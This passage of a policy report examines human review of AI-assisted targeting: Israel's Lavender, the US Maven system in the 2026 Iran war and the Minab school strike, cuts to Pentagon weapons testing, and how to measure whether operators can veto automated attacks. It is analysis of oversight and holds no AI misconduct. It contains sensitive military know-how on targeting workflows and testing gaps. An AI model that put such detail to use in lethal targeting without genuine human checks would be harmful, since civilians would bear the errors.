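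The people doing the reviews were under pressure. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," an intelligence officer said, in a quotation carried by the Israeli news site Ynet. In a book published under a pen name in 2021, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, had already described a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets and proposed a machine to relieve it.

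Reviewers could refuse a target, but refusing was riskier for them than approving. Each refusal lowered a total that commanders were watching, and the reviewer had to justify overruling a system the army had endorsed. A wrong approval looked the same as a right one on the day, and the reviewer might never learn who had been in the house. If someone did discover the mistake, the reviewer could point to the army's permission to adopt the list. An officer who wanted to avoid trouble would therefore approve even without any bias towards machines, and more training or a better screen would not have changed that.

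The IDF says it assesses the outcomes of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents as a result. That could correct the imbalance if reviewers learned of their mistakes, but the October statement includes no count of strikes on misidentified people.

### The duty to take feasible precautions

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must presume so. They must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, which amounts to a legal duty to use the veto. Israel has not joined the protocol, but customary law still requires it to take feasible precautions.

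The treaty sets no minimum review time and no maximum error rate. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A 20-second check might meet that standard when the target is a rocket crew about to fire. It is very difficult to defend when the target is a man whose name has been on a list for days, the army knows that about one name in ten is wrong, and a longer look is possible. Being male is also not evidence of being a fighter, since about half of Gaza's civilians are male. If a longer look would have revealed nothing because the file contained too little information, the presumption of civilian status should have protected him.

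Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed for *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), go further and conclude that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Their conclusion is persuasive if the system worked as the officers described. The IDF's best legal answer is that lawyers and operational staff examined the target after the 20-second review. Legality depends on the whole process, so a later check of the man's identity could make up for a poor early one.

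There is little evidence for such a later check. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* (2026) reports that air force and legal officials take part in strike decisions, and that the air force sometimes redirected missiles in flight when civilians unexpectedly appeared. Those vetoes worked and probably saved lives, but they depended on someone seeing a civilian near the target. A drone operator can see a child walk up to a house, but can't see that the man inside was once given a militant's old phone. Abraham's source said that once he had confirmed a target was male, the only question left was how many other people the bomb would kill.

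## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 US campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, the US military used AI software to help choose targets and hit more than 13,000 of them. On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US investigators have provisionally attributed the strike to their own forces. Anonymous officers made the claims about how fast Israel's Lavender worked, but senior US officials have publicly praised the speed of their own system. They have published far less about how people check its recommendations.

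### How a target reaches a commander

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main targeting software. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that it grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, when analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the project's founding director, said on the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that the current system combines about 170 sources of intelligence and, at its core, still detects, classifies and tracks objects.

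Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can also suggest and rank targets, and work out the munitions and fuel for a strike. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for Maven. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps Maven identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

The next steps depend on the kind of target. Planners select "deliberate" targets, such as naval bases, in advance. Albergotti's sources, mostly former officials, say that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, keeps a list of these targets compiled over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they usually have computer vision software compare satellite images for changes.

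A "dynamic" target appears during the fighting, for example when someone emerges from a bunker. Shanahan said software may help discover such a target, but staff must then nominate it and a commander must decide whether to hit it. The commander is usually a three-star officer in charge of one component of the force, such as its aircraft. The process can take less than ten minutes.

Both routes are in consent mode, but everyone involved depends on the same file. If the file is wrong about which buildings belong to a naval base, a lawyer's advice that the base is a lawful target will be wrong too. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the Pentagon is reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether attacks are legal. If so, the legal check may not be fully separate from the software it is supposed to check.

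### 13,000 targets in 38 days

Stanley told the subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not define either interval, but the seconds may refer to the time the software takes to produce a ranked target, and the hours to the time staff take to coordinate a strike. Neither figure measures how long a person spent checking a target.

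Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, said on the same panel as Shanahan that the 13,000 strikes took about 38 days. The pace was fastest at the start, with 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Washington Post (quoted in Georgia Tech, 2026).

| Period | Targets struck | Average interval | Reviewers always on duty, at 10 minutes per target | Reviewers always on duty, at 1 hour per target |
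|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 7 | 42 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | 4.2 minutes | 2 to 3 | 14 |

An average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't by itself prove that the checking was hurried, since many people can work at once and analysts could check the first day's targets before the war. Fourteen reviewers on duty around the clock could have given every target in the campaign an hour. A real review needs several specialists, who also spend time on targets they reject, but even five times as many people would be a small number for Central Command.

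The number of commanders who approve strikes is harder to increase. If one officer had approved all 342 targets on an average day, a twelve-hour shift would have allowed about two minutes for each. Several component commanders presumably shared the work, and they may have approved targets in batches, in which case an individual building could have received much less than two minutes. Feldstein asked the panel whether "seventy seconds" or a couple of minutes is enough for a meaningful review. Nobody outside the military knows whether either figure is close to the actual review time.

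Shanahan, who started Maven, was more worried about pressure on reviewers. He said they may start "rubber-stamping" targets if commanders demand more and more of them. Israeli officers made much the same complaint about Lavender.

### The school at Minab

The missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at around 10:45 a.m., according to the provincial governor, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In March, the newspaper reported at least 175 deaths. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission later counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

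The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door the same day, and fragments from the attack that are consistent with a Tomahawk. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March, a preliminary US military inquiry had also concluded that the United States was responsible.

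The cause seems to have been an outdated record. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and used to be inside its perimeter. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that a wall appeared between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency's coding of the target was out of date, according to Just Security's account of the preliminary inquiry. The New York Times gives as a partial explanation that Iran's navy had never been a top priority for the agency.

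Yet an American analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. According to The Decoder, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, others missed the analyst's note, and the databases involved were not connected. The school also had a public website and was active on social media, and Albergotti adds that Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

The veto at Minab therefore failed on the first condition, noticing the error. The school had been behind its own wall for about a decade, so there was enough time to catch this error, but the reviewers had a great many other targets to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the military added hundreds of locations to its potential target lists in the weeks before the war, although it is unclear whether the school was one of them. Albergotti's sources don't know whether anyone asked for a comparison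 of old and new images, which could have revealed the wall. Without it, they say, a reviewer with the outdated file had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

There were also fewer people whose job was to raise such doubts. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drastically reduced it soon after taking office in 2025.

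Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the strike could not be dismissed as "a blameless mistake", because the military had not taken all feasible precautions. The argument is convincing for a fixed target. The military had years to study the site, and it is hard to argue that an internet search was not feasible in that time.

The Pentagon has been slow to report on the strike. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July, more than 120 days after the strike, that there was no final public account, even though a US official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In September the United States still had not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

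### Whether the software contributed

An AI tool could have contributed by misidentifying the school as a military building, repeating a mistake already in the records, or leading people to skip a check they would otherwise have made.

The known error is the outdated target coding, which came from an intelligence agency. Nothing public suggests that the software misidentified the building by itself, but there is some evidence that it repeated the error. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

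Bloomberg's investigation is also the main evidence that people relied on AI instead of checking. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, and the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) both summarise it, so neither independently confirms it. Officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that excessive reliance on AI was one cause, along with flawed intelligence and old satellite images. Erfan also lists staffing cuts. Erfan's headline is too strong, since the Pentagon has published no findings and the officials named several causes.

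In March, Albergotti had concluded instead that humans, not AI, were to blame. His sources said the base would have been a deliberate target on an existing list, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. But they were largely describing how the process normally works. Bloomberg's sources took part in the inquiry and spoke six months later, so their account probably deserves more weight. In both accounts, the underlying error was human and was made long before the war.

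David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike. He is very likely right, because the process requires a human to make it, but he was giving an opinion about an inquiry whose results are secret. His statement also does not establish how much that person knew. If Maven's recommendation came from the same outdated coding that was already in the file, it was no more an independent check than the Tornado's silent transponder had been in 2003.

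### Software that looks for mistakes

The best argument for more AI in targeting is that it could have prevented the strike on the school. Albergotti points out that software can search far more material than a team of analysts, and that either a closer look at satellite images or an internet search might have prevented the strike. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose (2026) that his staff often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Central Command seems to agree that AI can help. According to The Yeshiva World, it has tightened its targeting procedures since the Minab strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

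An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose that 1 percent of 13,000 proposed targets, or 130, are wrong, and that reviewers have 1,300 hours to check them. If they divide their time equally, each target gets six minutes. Suppose instead that software first compares each file with recent images and public records, and flags 80 percent of the wrong targets and 5 percent of the right ones. It would flag about 750 targets, and reviewers who checked only those could spend about an hour and three quarters on each.

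Flagging also keeps reviewers attentive, because about one in seven flagged targets is wrong. In the unsorted list, only one in a hundred is wrong, so reviewers soon stop expecting errors.

However, the software in this example misses 26 wrong targets, and reviewers who trust it will hardly look at those. The result also depends on the checking software having different information from the software that proposed the target. If both used the same outdated database, the check would miss the resulting mistakes. At Minab, connecting the databases so that the analyst's note appeared in the target file might have helped as much as a better AI model.

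There is also little evidence on how reviewers respond to such warnings during a war, and a warning helps only if the reviewer can delay the strike because of it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) observes that standard tests of AI models reveal little about people working under time pressure in a military hierarchy, and don't adequately measure over-reliance.

### A Ranger's case for human judgment

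In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) draws on his own mistake to argue for keeping the decision to kill with humans. In August 2009, his platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded.

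Ramos accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision. He argues that software matches patterns of pixels, while a soldier has to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

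His own story is awkward evidence for his conclusion, because human judgment failed even though he had good information and experienced men. It better supports his point about responsibility, because he immediately told his commander that the decision had been his, and no one has publicly done the same for Minab.

The argument also has to change when planners choose a building from a file. An officer approving a cruise missile strike can't watch how people behave in the street, so most of the judgment that Ramos describes has to happen earlier. At Minab, the analyst exercised that judgment by noticing that the site had changed, but the military then lost track of the finding.

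### The September hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), on whether people can keep up with the software. The commission is a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that holds hearings but does not write laws. The five witnesses included Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, but nobody from the Pentagon. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), the witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

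Software can shape a decision before anyone approves it. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a June briefing by Human Rights Watch for UN talks, notes that militaries are bringing AI into decisions about whom to attack and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. A commander who sees a low estimate of civilian deaths has less reason to refuse a strike, whether or not the estimate is right.

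The Pentagon responds to such criticism by saying that people make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in a March video statement quoted by Newswav, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, similarly told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it.

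This answer is compatible with the witnesses' doubts about what the approval is worth. By Deptula's distinction, Maven only supported the process at Minab, and the strike still went ahead. The distinction matters for a weapon that chooses its own targets, but it doesn't help tell a careful approval from a careless one.

### What would prove that people decide

A list of who approved each strike would be enough to prove Cooper's statement literally true. To establish that those people were exercising a working veto, the Pentagon would need a fuller record of each target:

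- what the software recommended, from which sources, and how old they were;
- which evidence each reviewer opened and how long they spent on it;
- whether they approved, changed or refused the recommendation, and why;
- what investigators later found at the site.

Much of this may already exist. Stanley says Maven has more than 50,000 users who work through common workflows, and such software usually records who did what and when.

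The public figures are too imprecise to replace such a record. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude within Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Washington Post also gives 1,000 as the number of targets struck in that period. If both are right and refer to the same targets, people refused almost none of the suggestions. More likely, the two figures are versions of one number, and somebody confused suggestions with strikes. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct, so they can't determine the difference between suggestions and strikes, which is the most basic measure of a veto.

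Even an accurate refusal rate would mean little without the investigators' findings. A rate of 1 percent would be excellent if reviewers had refused every wrong recommendation and no others, but terrible if 10 percent of the recommendations were wrong. Review time is also a poor measure by itself, since a reviewer can spend an hour on an outdated file without learning anything useful.

The Pentagon could plant errors to measure how many reviewers catch. In an exercise, testers could take 60 sites that have changed use, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, restore their old military coding, and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers caught all 60, their miss rate for such errors would probably be below 5 percent. If they caught 30, Cooper's statement would still be true but no longer reassuring. The test would have to use each reviewer's normal workload, because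 the same person may catch an error on a quiet day and miss it among 300 other targets.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes that lawmakers ask defence officials how they use AI in targeting and how they protect civilians. An earlier exchange suggests the answers may be disappointing. According to Newswav, US forces acknowledged that AI helped them carry out dozens of attacks in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. But Tech Policy Press reports that when critics asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq that year, the defence department replied that it was impossible to determine whether it had used AI. If that is still true, the department also cannot count how often its officers rejected the software's recommendations.

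## The cuts to the Pentagon's weapons testing office and its withdrawn reports

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) could measure how often operators catch a weapon's mistakes and report the results to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. In July 2026, the office removed 25 years of its annual reports from its public website, so outsiders have one less way to check what the military says about its weapons.

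### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

Congress created the Pentagon's weapons testing office in 1983 after a series of scandals over poorly tested weapons. A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites as examples the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The Senate voted for the new office by 91 to 5. In 1986, Congress also made it responsible for live-fire testing, which examines how well equipment survives being shot at. Congress did so after allegations that Army officials had misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

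The armed services usually run the trials, while DOT&E approves their plans, sends observers, and writes its own judgement for the defense secretary and Congress. The law protects the office's independence. The president appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and "without regard to political affiliation", according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. Another passage, reproduced by PolicyRisk, makes the director independent of the officials who buy weapons and bars the director from any role in developmental testing except giving advice. Otherwise, the office could end up judging a weapon it had helped develop.

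The office's main power is to report what it finds. Officials told CNN, in an article carried by KTVZ, that the office cannot legally shut down a programme when it finds problems. It can reject a test plan but seldom does. In fiscal year 2025, it approved 87 plans and rejected one, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Problems can also persist after the office reports them. DOT&E found inadequate training in tests of four successive versions of the Patriot's software.

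### Getting on the oversight list

DOT&E oversees only the programmes on its oversight list. A programme can qualify if it is expensive enough to count as a major one, if Congress or the Pentagon takes a strong interest in it, or if it provides a critical capability or significantly changes a weapon. The last two criteria leave wide discretion. Autonomy is not a criterion, so a cheap drone that selects its own targets does not automatically qualify.

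Many new weapons also take a fast route called the "middle tier of acquisition", intended for prototypes and rapid fielding. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the list. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports that DOT&E staff said the services might use this route to avoid some testing. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons on any route, but it does not guarantee that DOT&E will oversee that testing.

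### Hegseth's order and the staff figures

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, cut its civilian workforce and end its contractor support. Capaccio's *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* quotes him as saying that an internal review had found "redundant and nonessential functions" that affected how quickly the military could field weapons. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

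The most widely quoted result is a 76 percent fall in authorised civilian posts, from 126 to 30. Warren's office attributes these figures to GAO's briefing, but a table of posts by area in GAO's report adds up to 89 before the order.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
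| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The other 37 posts may belong to parts of the office that the table leaves out. If 89 is the right starting point, the cut was 66 percent. Defense News gives 74 percent and Capaccio 75, both close to the figure based on 126. The small differences could come from rounding, including military staff, or counting people instead of posts. An office rarely fills all its authorised posts, so fewer people may have left than these figures imply.

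More importantly, the usual figures leave out changes after June 2025. By January 2026, the office had regained 15 posts, ten of them in space and cyber. Land warfare, which had the most specialists before the order, regained one post.

The figures for programmes also differ. GAO counts 265 on the oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, a fall of 35 percent. POGO, a group that monitors government, gives 251 and 152. The 152 comes from a list that became public in early August 2025, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. DOT&E counted 173 on 30 September. The office may have added programmes in between, or the public list may have excluded classified ones. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E oversaw 309 programmes.

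The fall in the count somewhat overstates the loss of oversight. DOT&E merged some entries, and it dropped the M10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, because the Army had cancelled it. Removing the Army's new rifles from operational oversight is harder to defend. In trials, most of the automatic rifles fitted with a new electronic sight "did not retain zero", meaning that the sight and the barrel did not stay aligned. Soldiers also reported ill effects from gases from their weapons. DOT&E ended its oversight of the rifles' operational testing in July 2025 because the tests and reports needed for the fielding decisions were complete. It no longer has to monitor any later trials of whether the Army has fixed these faults.

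### What the remaining testers can cover

DOT&E's action officers, the staff who follow individual weapons, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The four warfare areas in GAO's table had 62 posts for 265 programmes before the order, or 4.3 programmes per post. They had 28 posts in January 2026 and 173 programmes, or 6.2 programmes per post, an increase of about 45 percent.

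A stoppage on a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data, disrupted the staff's access to those data for about two months. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

According to GAO, the staff said the cuts had raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". An operator can sometimes allow for a known fault, such as a radar that creates false tracks when another radar is nearby, but not for one that nobody has recorded.

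Much of this evidence comes from interviews with the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. But at least one missed test is documented. DOT&E acknowledged in its annual report that it could not observe an August 2025 cyber assessment of the Pentagon's office software "due to staffing shortages". The same shortage could leave DOT&E without an observer at a weapons test where a crew tries to stop an engagement a few seconds too late. An observer could record that attempt even if the service's summary mentioned only that the missile had hit its target.

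### The argument for a smaller office

The Pentagon argues that developers and the armed services already test their weapons, so another layer costs money and delays equipment that troops need. It described the cuts as "rooting out redundancies" in a CNN article carried by KTVZ, and denied any connection with Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. GAO agrees that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. Delay can also kill people, such as soldiers waiting for a weapon that would protect them from drones.

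The weakness of this argument is that DOT&E mostly checks the services' trials and does not repeat them. That outside check is useful because the services have a stake in the results. *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, published by Responsible Statecraft, quotes Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, as saying that military testers "ultimately answer to the service", whose leaders want to field weapons quickly.

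The office's recent findings support keeping that check. In fiscal 2025, it rated only three of 13 systems fully suitable, a category that covers things like reliability, safety and training. It could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and rated four of them, or 36 percent, fully effective, compared with 53 percent in the previous nine years. The sample is too small to establish a decline, since a result this low would happen by chance about one time in five even if nothing had changed. But the ratings show that weapons still reach this stage with serious faults.

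Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments have found no undue delays or expense from operational testing. The Pentagon could strengthen its case by publishing the internal review that Hegseth cited. In their August 2026 letter, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked for the analysis behind the order. They also asked for any work by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting body, whose involvement in the review the Pentagon had acknowledged.

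### Congress and the budget

The nearly 80 percent cut to the office's budget that the press attributed to Hegseth seems to describe his planned savings, not what Congress provided. A saving of $300 million would be 80 percent of a $375 million budget. But for fiscal 2026, negotiators from both houses agreed on $336 million for Pentagon test activities, including the office, which Capaccio reports was about $18 million more than the White House had requested.

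The negotiators also expressed concern about the staff cuts and directed Hegseth to explain, within two months of the bill becoming law, how he would maintain rigorous independent testing. That instruction was not legally binding, but a provision in the 2026 defence act does require the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. According to the letter from Warren and Norcross, as of May 2026 the Pentagon had still not justified the reorganisation or provided the analysis Congress had demanded.

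The administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds for fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft. If the cut is measured against the $336 million, about $112 million would remain. This seems unlikely to satisfy the 2026 act unless the Pentagon can show that the office needs only a third of its former budget.

Congress may write further protections into the 2027 defence act. The House bill, as listed by Bill Sponsor, has a section on the office's deputy directors, presumably because Hegseth's reorganisation eliminated those senior civilian posts. GAO had found that the deputies put the office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes. The Senate bill would add testing duties for autonomous systems. Congress had not passed the act as of early September, according to the Congressional Research Service.

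### The removal of 25 years of reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to its annual reports from its website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. The reports are now officially available only through a secure site that requires a Common Access Card, an identity card for military personnel, officials and some contractors.

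The Pentagon told Responsible Statecraft that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" from the reports into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. This concern is reasonable in principle. One report might mention that a radar takes a long time to set up and another that it works poorly in the cold, and software can quickly combine thousands of such details.

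But removing the links does little to prevent this. Foreign governments have had years to download the reports, and POGO has put copies in its archive. On 17 August, POGO found that anyone who knew their addresses could still open many of the files on the Pentagon's website. An intelligence service could find them easily, while an ordinary reader might assume they were gone.

The removal also appears to conflict with two laws. The first requires the director to give Congress an unrestricted version of the annual report if the original is classified or labeled "controlled unclassified information", which limits who can see it. The second, quoted by POGO, requires the Pentagon to post on a public website reports that it must by law submit to Congress. The case for public access depends mainly on the second law, because DOT&E could comply with the first by giving Congress an unrestricted copy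 without posting it online.

The Pentagon has restricted these reports before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it took them off the internet, though the Center for Public Integrity noted that journalists and the public could still get a printed copy. Thomas Christie, a former director, wanted them back online and pointed out that the law already allowed a separate classified version for sensitive details. In September 2010, *DOT&E And The Internet* (Liang, 2010) reported that every report from 1999 to 2009 was back on the office's website. The Biden administration later planned to label the reports as controlled information but dropped the plan after public criticism.

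Shortly before the latest removal, the Pentagon had also blocked GAO's 2026 assessment of the F-35 fighter, telling the auditor that the entire report was controlled information. According to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026), this had not happened in two decades of yearly F-35 reports.

Warren and Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August, asking him to restore the reports immediately and to answer 26 questions by 26 August, including what analysis had led to the removal. At the end of August, Defense News reported that readers still needed a Common Access Card to open the collection. The next annual report may matter more than the old ones, because nobody outside the government has a copy of it yet. The official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not say whether future reports would appear only on the restricted site.

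### AI and operators in the fiscal 2025 report

The fiscal 2025 report, published in March 2026, was the last before the removal. It presents the difficulty of testing AI and autonomy largely as a shortage of equipment and skills. DOT&E wants realistic simulated ranges for autonomous systems, places to test several uncrewed vehicles together safely, and staff who can analyse enough data to measure the risks of systems that use AI. It also plans to study what expertise the Pentagon's test workforce has lost in the recent cuts.

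The office considers it "more critical than ever" to assess how usable systems are and how much workload, fatigue and frustration they cause operators. It adds that "surveys are often the only means to evaluate these issues". That is true of frustration, which only the operator can describe, but less so of workload. Testers can also measure workload by giving the operator a small extra task and timing how much more slowly they respond to it as the main job gets busier.

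A survey can't measure whether an operator's veto works. An operator who missed every false target may report a comfortable workload and high confidence, since nothing seemed to go wrong. Surveys are more useful after a trial with planted errors, when testers can ask whether the operator overlooked a warning or saw it and trusted the machine anyway.

The office openly reports how often it lacks enough evidence. It judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The causes of the shortfalls included simulations that were not good enough and prototypes that differed from the weapons troops would receive. In ten of its 28 system reports, it had too little data for a full assessment.

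### What readers can learn about a Patriot radar's override

The Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS) is the Army's replacement for the Patriot's radar. Its tracks feed the software that classifies targets and can engage them automatically, so a false or misidentified track could lead to the kind of error that killed the airmen in 2003.

The LTAMDS entry describes the Army's tests of three prototypes between July and December 2024, which DOT&E observed. The tests included one missile flight test and other live events, with stand-ins for ballistic missiles and aircraft. The Army could not follow the approved test plan because of limitations in the system and the test range. DOT&E concluded that the radar was "not currently suitable" because it had low reliability and took too long to set up and pack away. The office could not judge how well the radar worked against ballistic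 missiles because the simulations were not valid for the test.

These unflattering facts show why the public reports are valuable. But the accounts of testing and performance omit whether any friendly aircraft took part, how often the radar misidentified one, whether a crew had to refuse an engagement, which mode the connected weapons were in, and how much time the operators had. DOT&E's findings on effectiveness against aircraft are in a classified report from April 2025. Someone with only the public entry therefore can't tell whether the Army tested the override and kept the results secret, or never tested it.

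The Army may field the radar before anyone answers that question publicly. It planned to send two specially configured units to Guam between October and December 2026, after another round of tests that would omit cybersecurity. DOT&E's planned report on those tests would also be classified.

### Official guidance on testing autonomy

In December 2024, DOT&E issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual may soon change, because the office said in its fiscal 2025 report that it plans to "reexamine and overhaul" the Pentagon's test policies, guidance and manuals to support Hegseth's faster approach to buying weapons.

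Part of the plan is to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. This could improve vetoes, because testers who join a programme early can ask for a longer delay before launch or an extra abort step while the design is still easy to change. GAO also recommends involving testers early, and reported in December 2025 that the Pentagon policies covering most weapons spending largely did not require it. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had not acted on any of that report's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

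The danger is that evidence from the developer's engineers, who know how the software fails, will replace evidence from ordinary crews. Pooling data from the two groups is reasonable for counting how often a missile obeys an abort command, but not for estimating how often a soldier would decide to send one.

DOT&E's published criteria for a good test plan include realistic missions with real users, equipment like what troops will receive, validated simulations and enough funding. A tester could use the first criterion to justify a trial of the veto, since crews on real missions encounter friendly aircraft. But no criterion specifically requires a trial in which the right decision is a veto.

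### How to measure a veto

A proper test would record each of the four conditions separately, along with the harm done by refusing too often.

| What has to happen | What testers would record |
|---|---|
| The operator notices the error | Whether and when the operator questions the track or opens its history |
| The operator judges it an error | What the operator thinks the target is, before anyone reveals the answer |
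| The operator acts in time | Seconds between the stop order and the last moment it could work |
| The system obeys | Whether the weapon's own log confirms that it stopped |
| Correct attacks go ahead | The share of correct attacks that the operator stops |

DOT&E already promotes "design of experiments", a method that would make such a test affordable by planning trials so that each one helps answer several questions. Testers might want to compare consent mode with exception mode, a light workload with a heavy one, 40 seconds to decide with 10, and friendly aircraft with false tracks. These four choices make 16 combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so a test with eight wrong attacks in each needs 128 wrong attacks.

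Every comparison can use all 128 wrong attacks. To study workload, for example, testers compare the 64 under a light workload with the 64 under a heavy one. If operators stopped 90 percent of wrong attacks under a light workload but 70 percent under a heavy one, a test of this size would detect the difference about four times in five. Four separate experiments, each equally able to detect such a difference, would need about 500 wrong attacks in total.

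The errors also have to be rare enough that crews don't expect one in every engagement. If one engagement in ten contains an error, the test needs 1,280 engagements, or 64 each for 20 crews. At eight an hour, each crew would spend one working day in a simulator. The testers would probably need somewhat more than 20 crews, because a crew that misses one error is more likely to miss the next, so its results are not independent.

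Live trials would then have to confirm that crews behave similarly with real equipment, because an invalid simulation can leave a test without an answer, as happened with LTAMDS. For an air defence system, the obvious live trial is to fly friendly aircraft past a crew whose launchers cannot fire and see whether the crew tries to engage the aircraft. The Army would have to borrow the aircraft from the other services. According to the fiscal 2025 report, it depends on those services for fighters to test how well air defence systems track and identify targets, because it no longer has its own.

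## The 2026 fights over contracts and law on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's testing office can report that a veto does not work, but it cannot stop the weapon from entering service. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to set firmer limits through the terms of its contract, and a group of senators tried to do so through the annual defence bill. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business and then a federal appeal, and the senators got their rules through committee.

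### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

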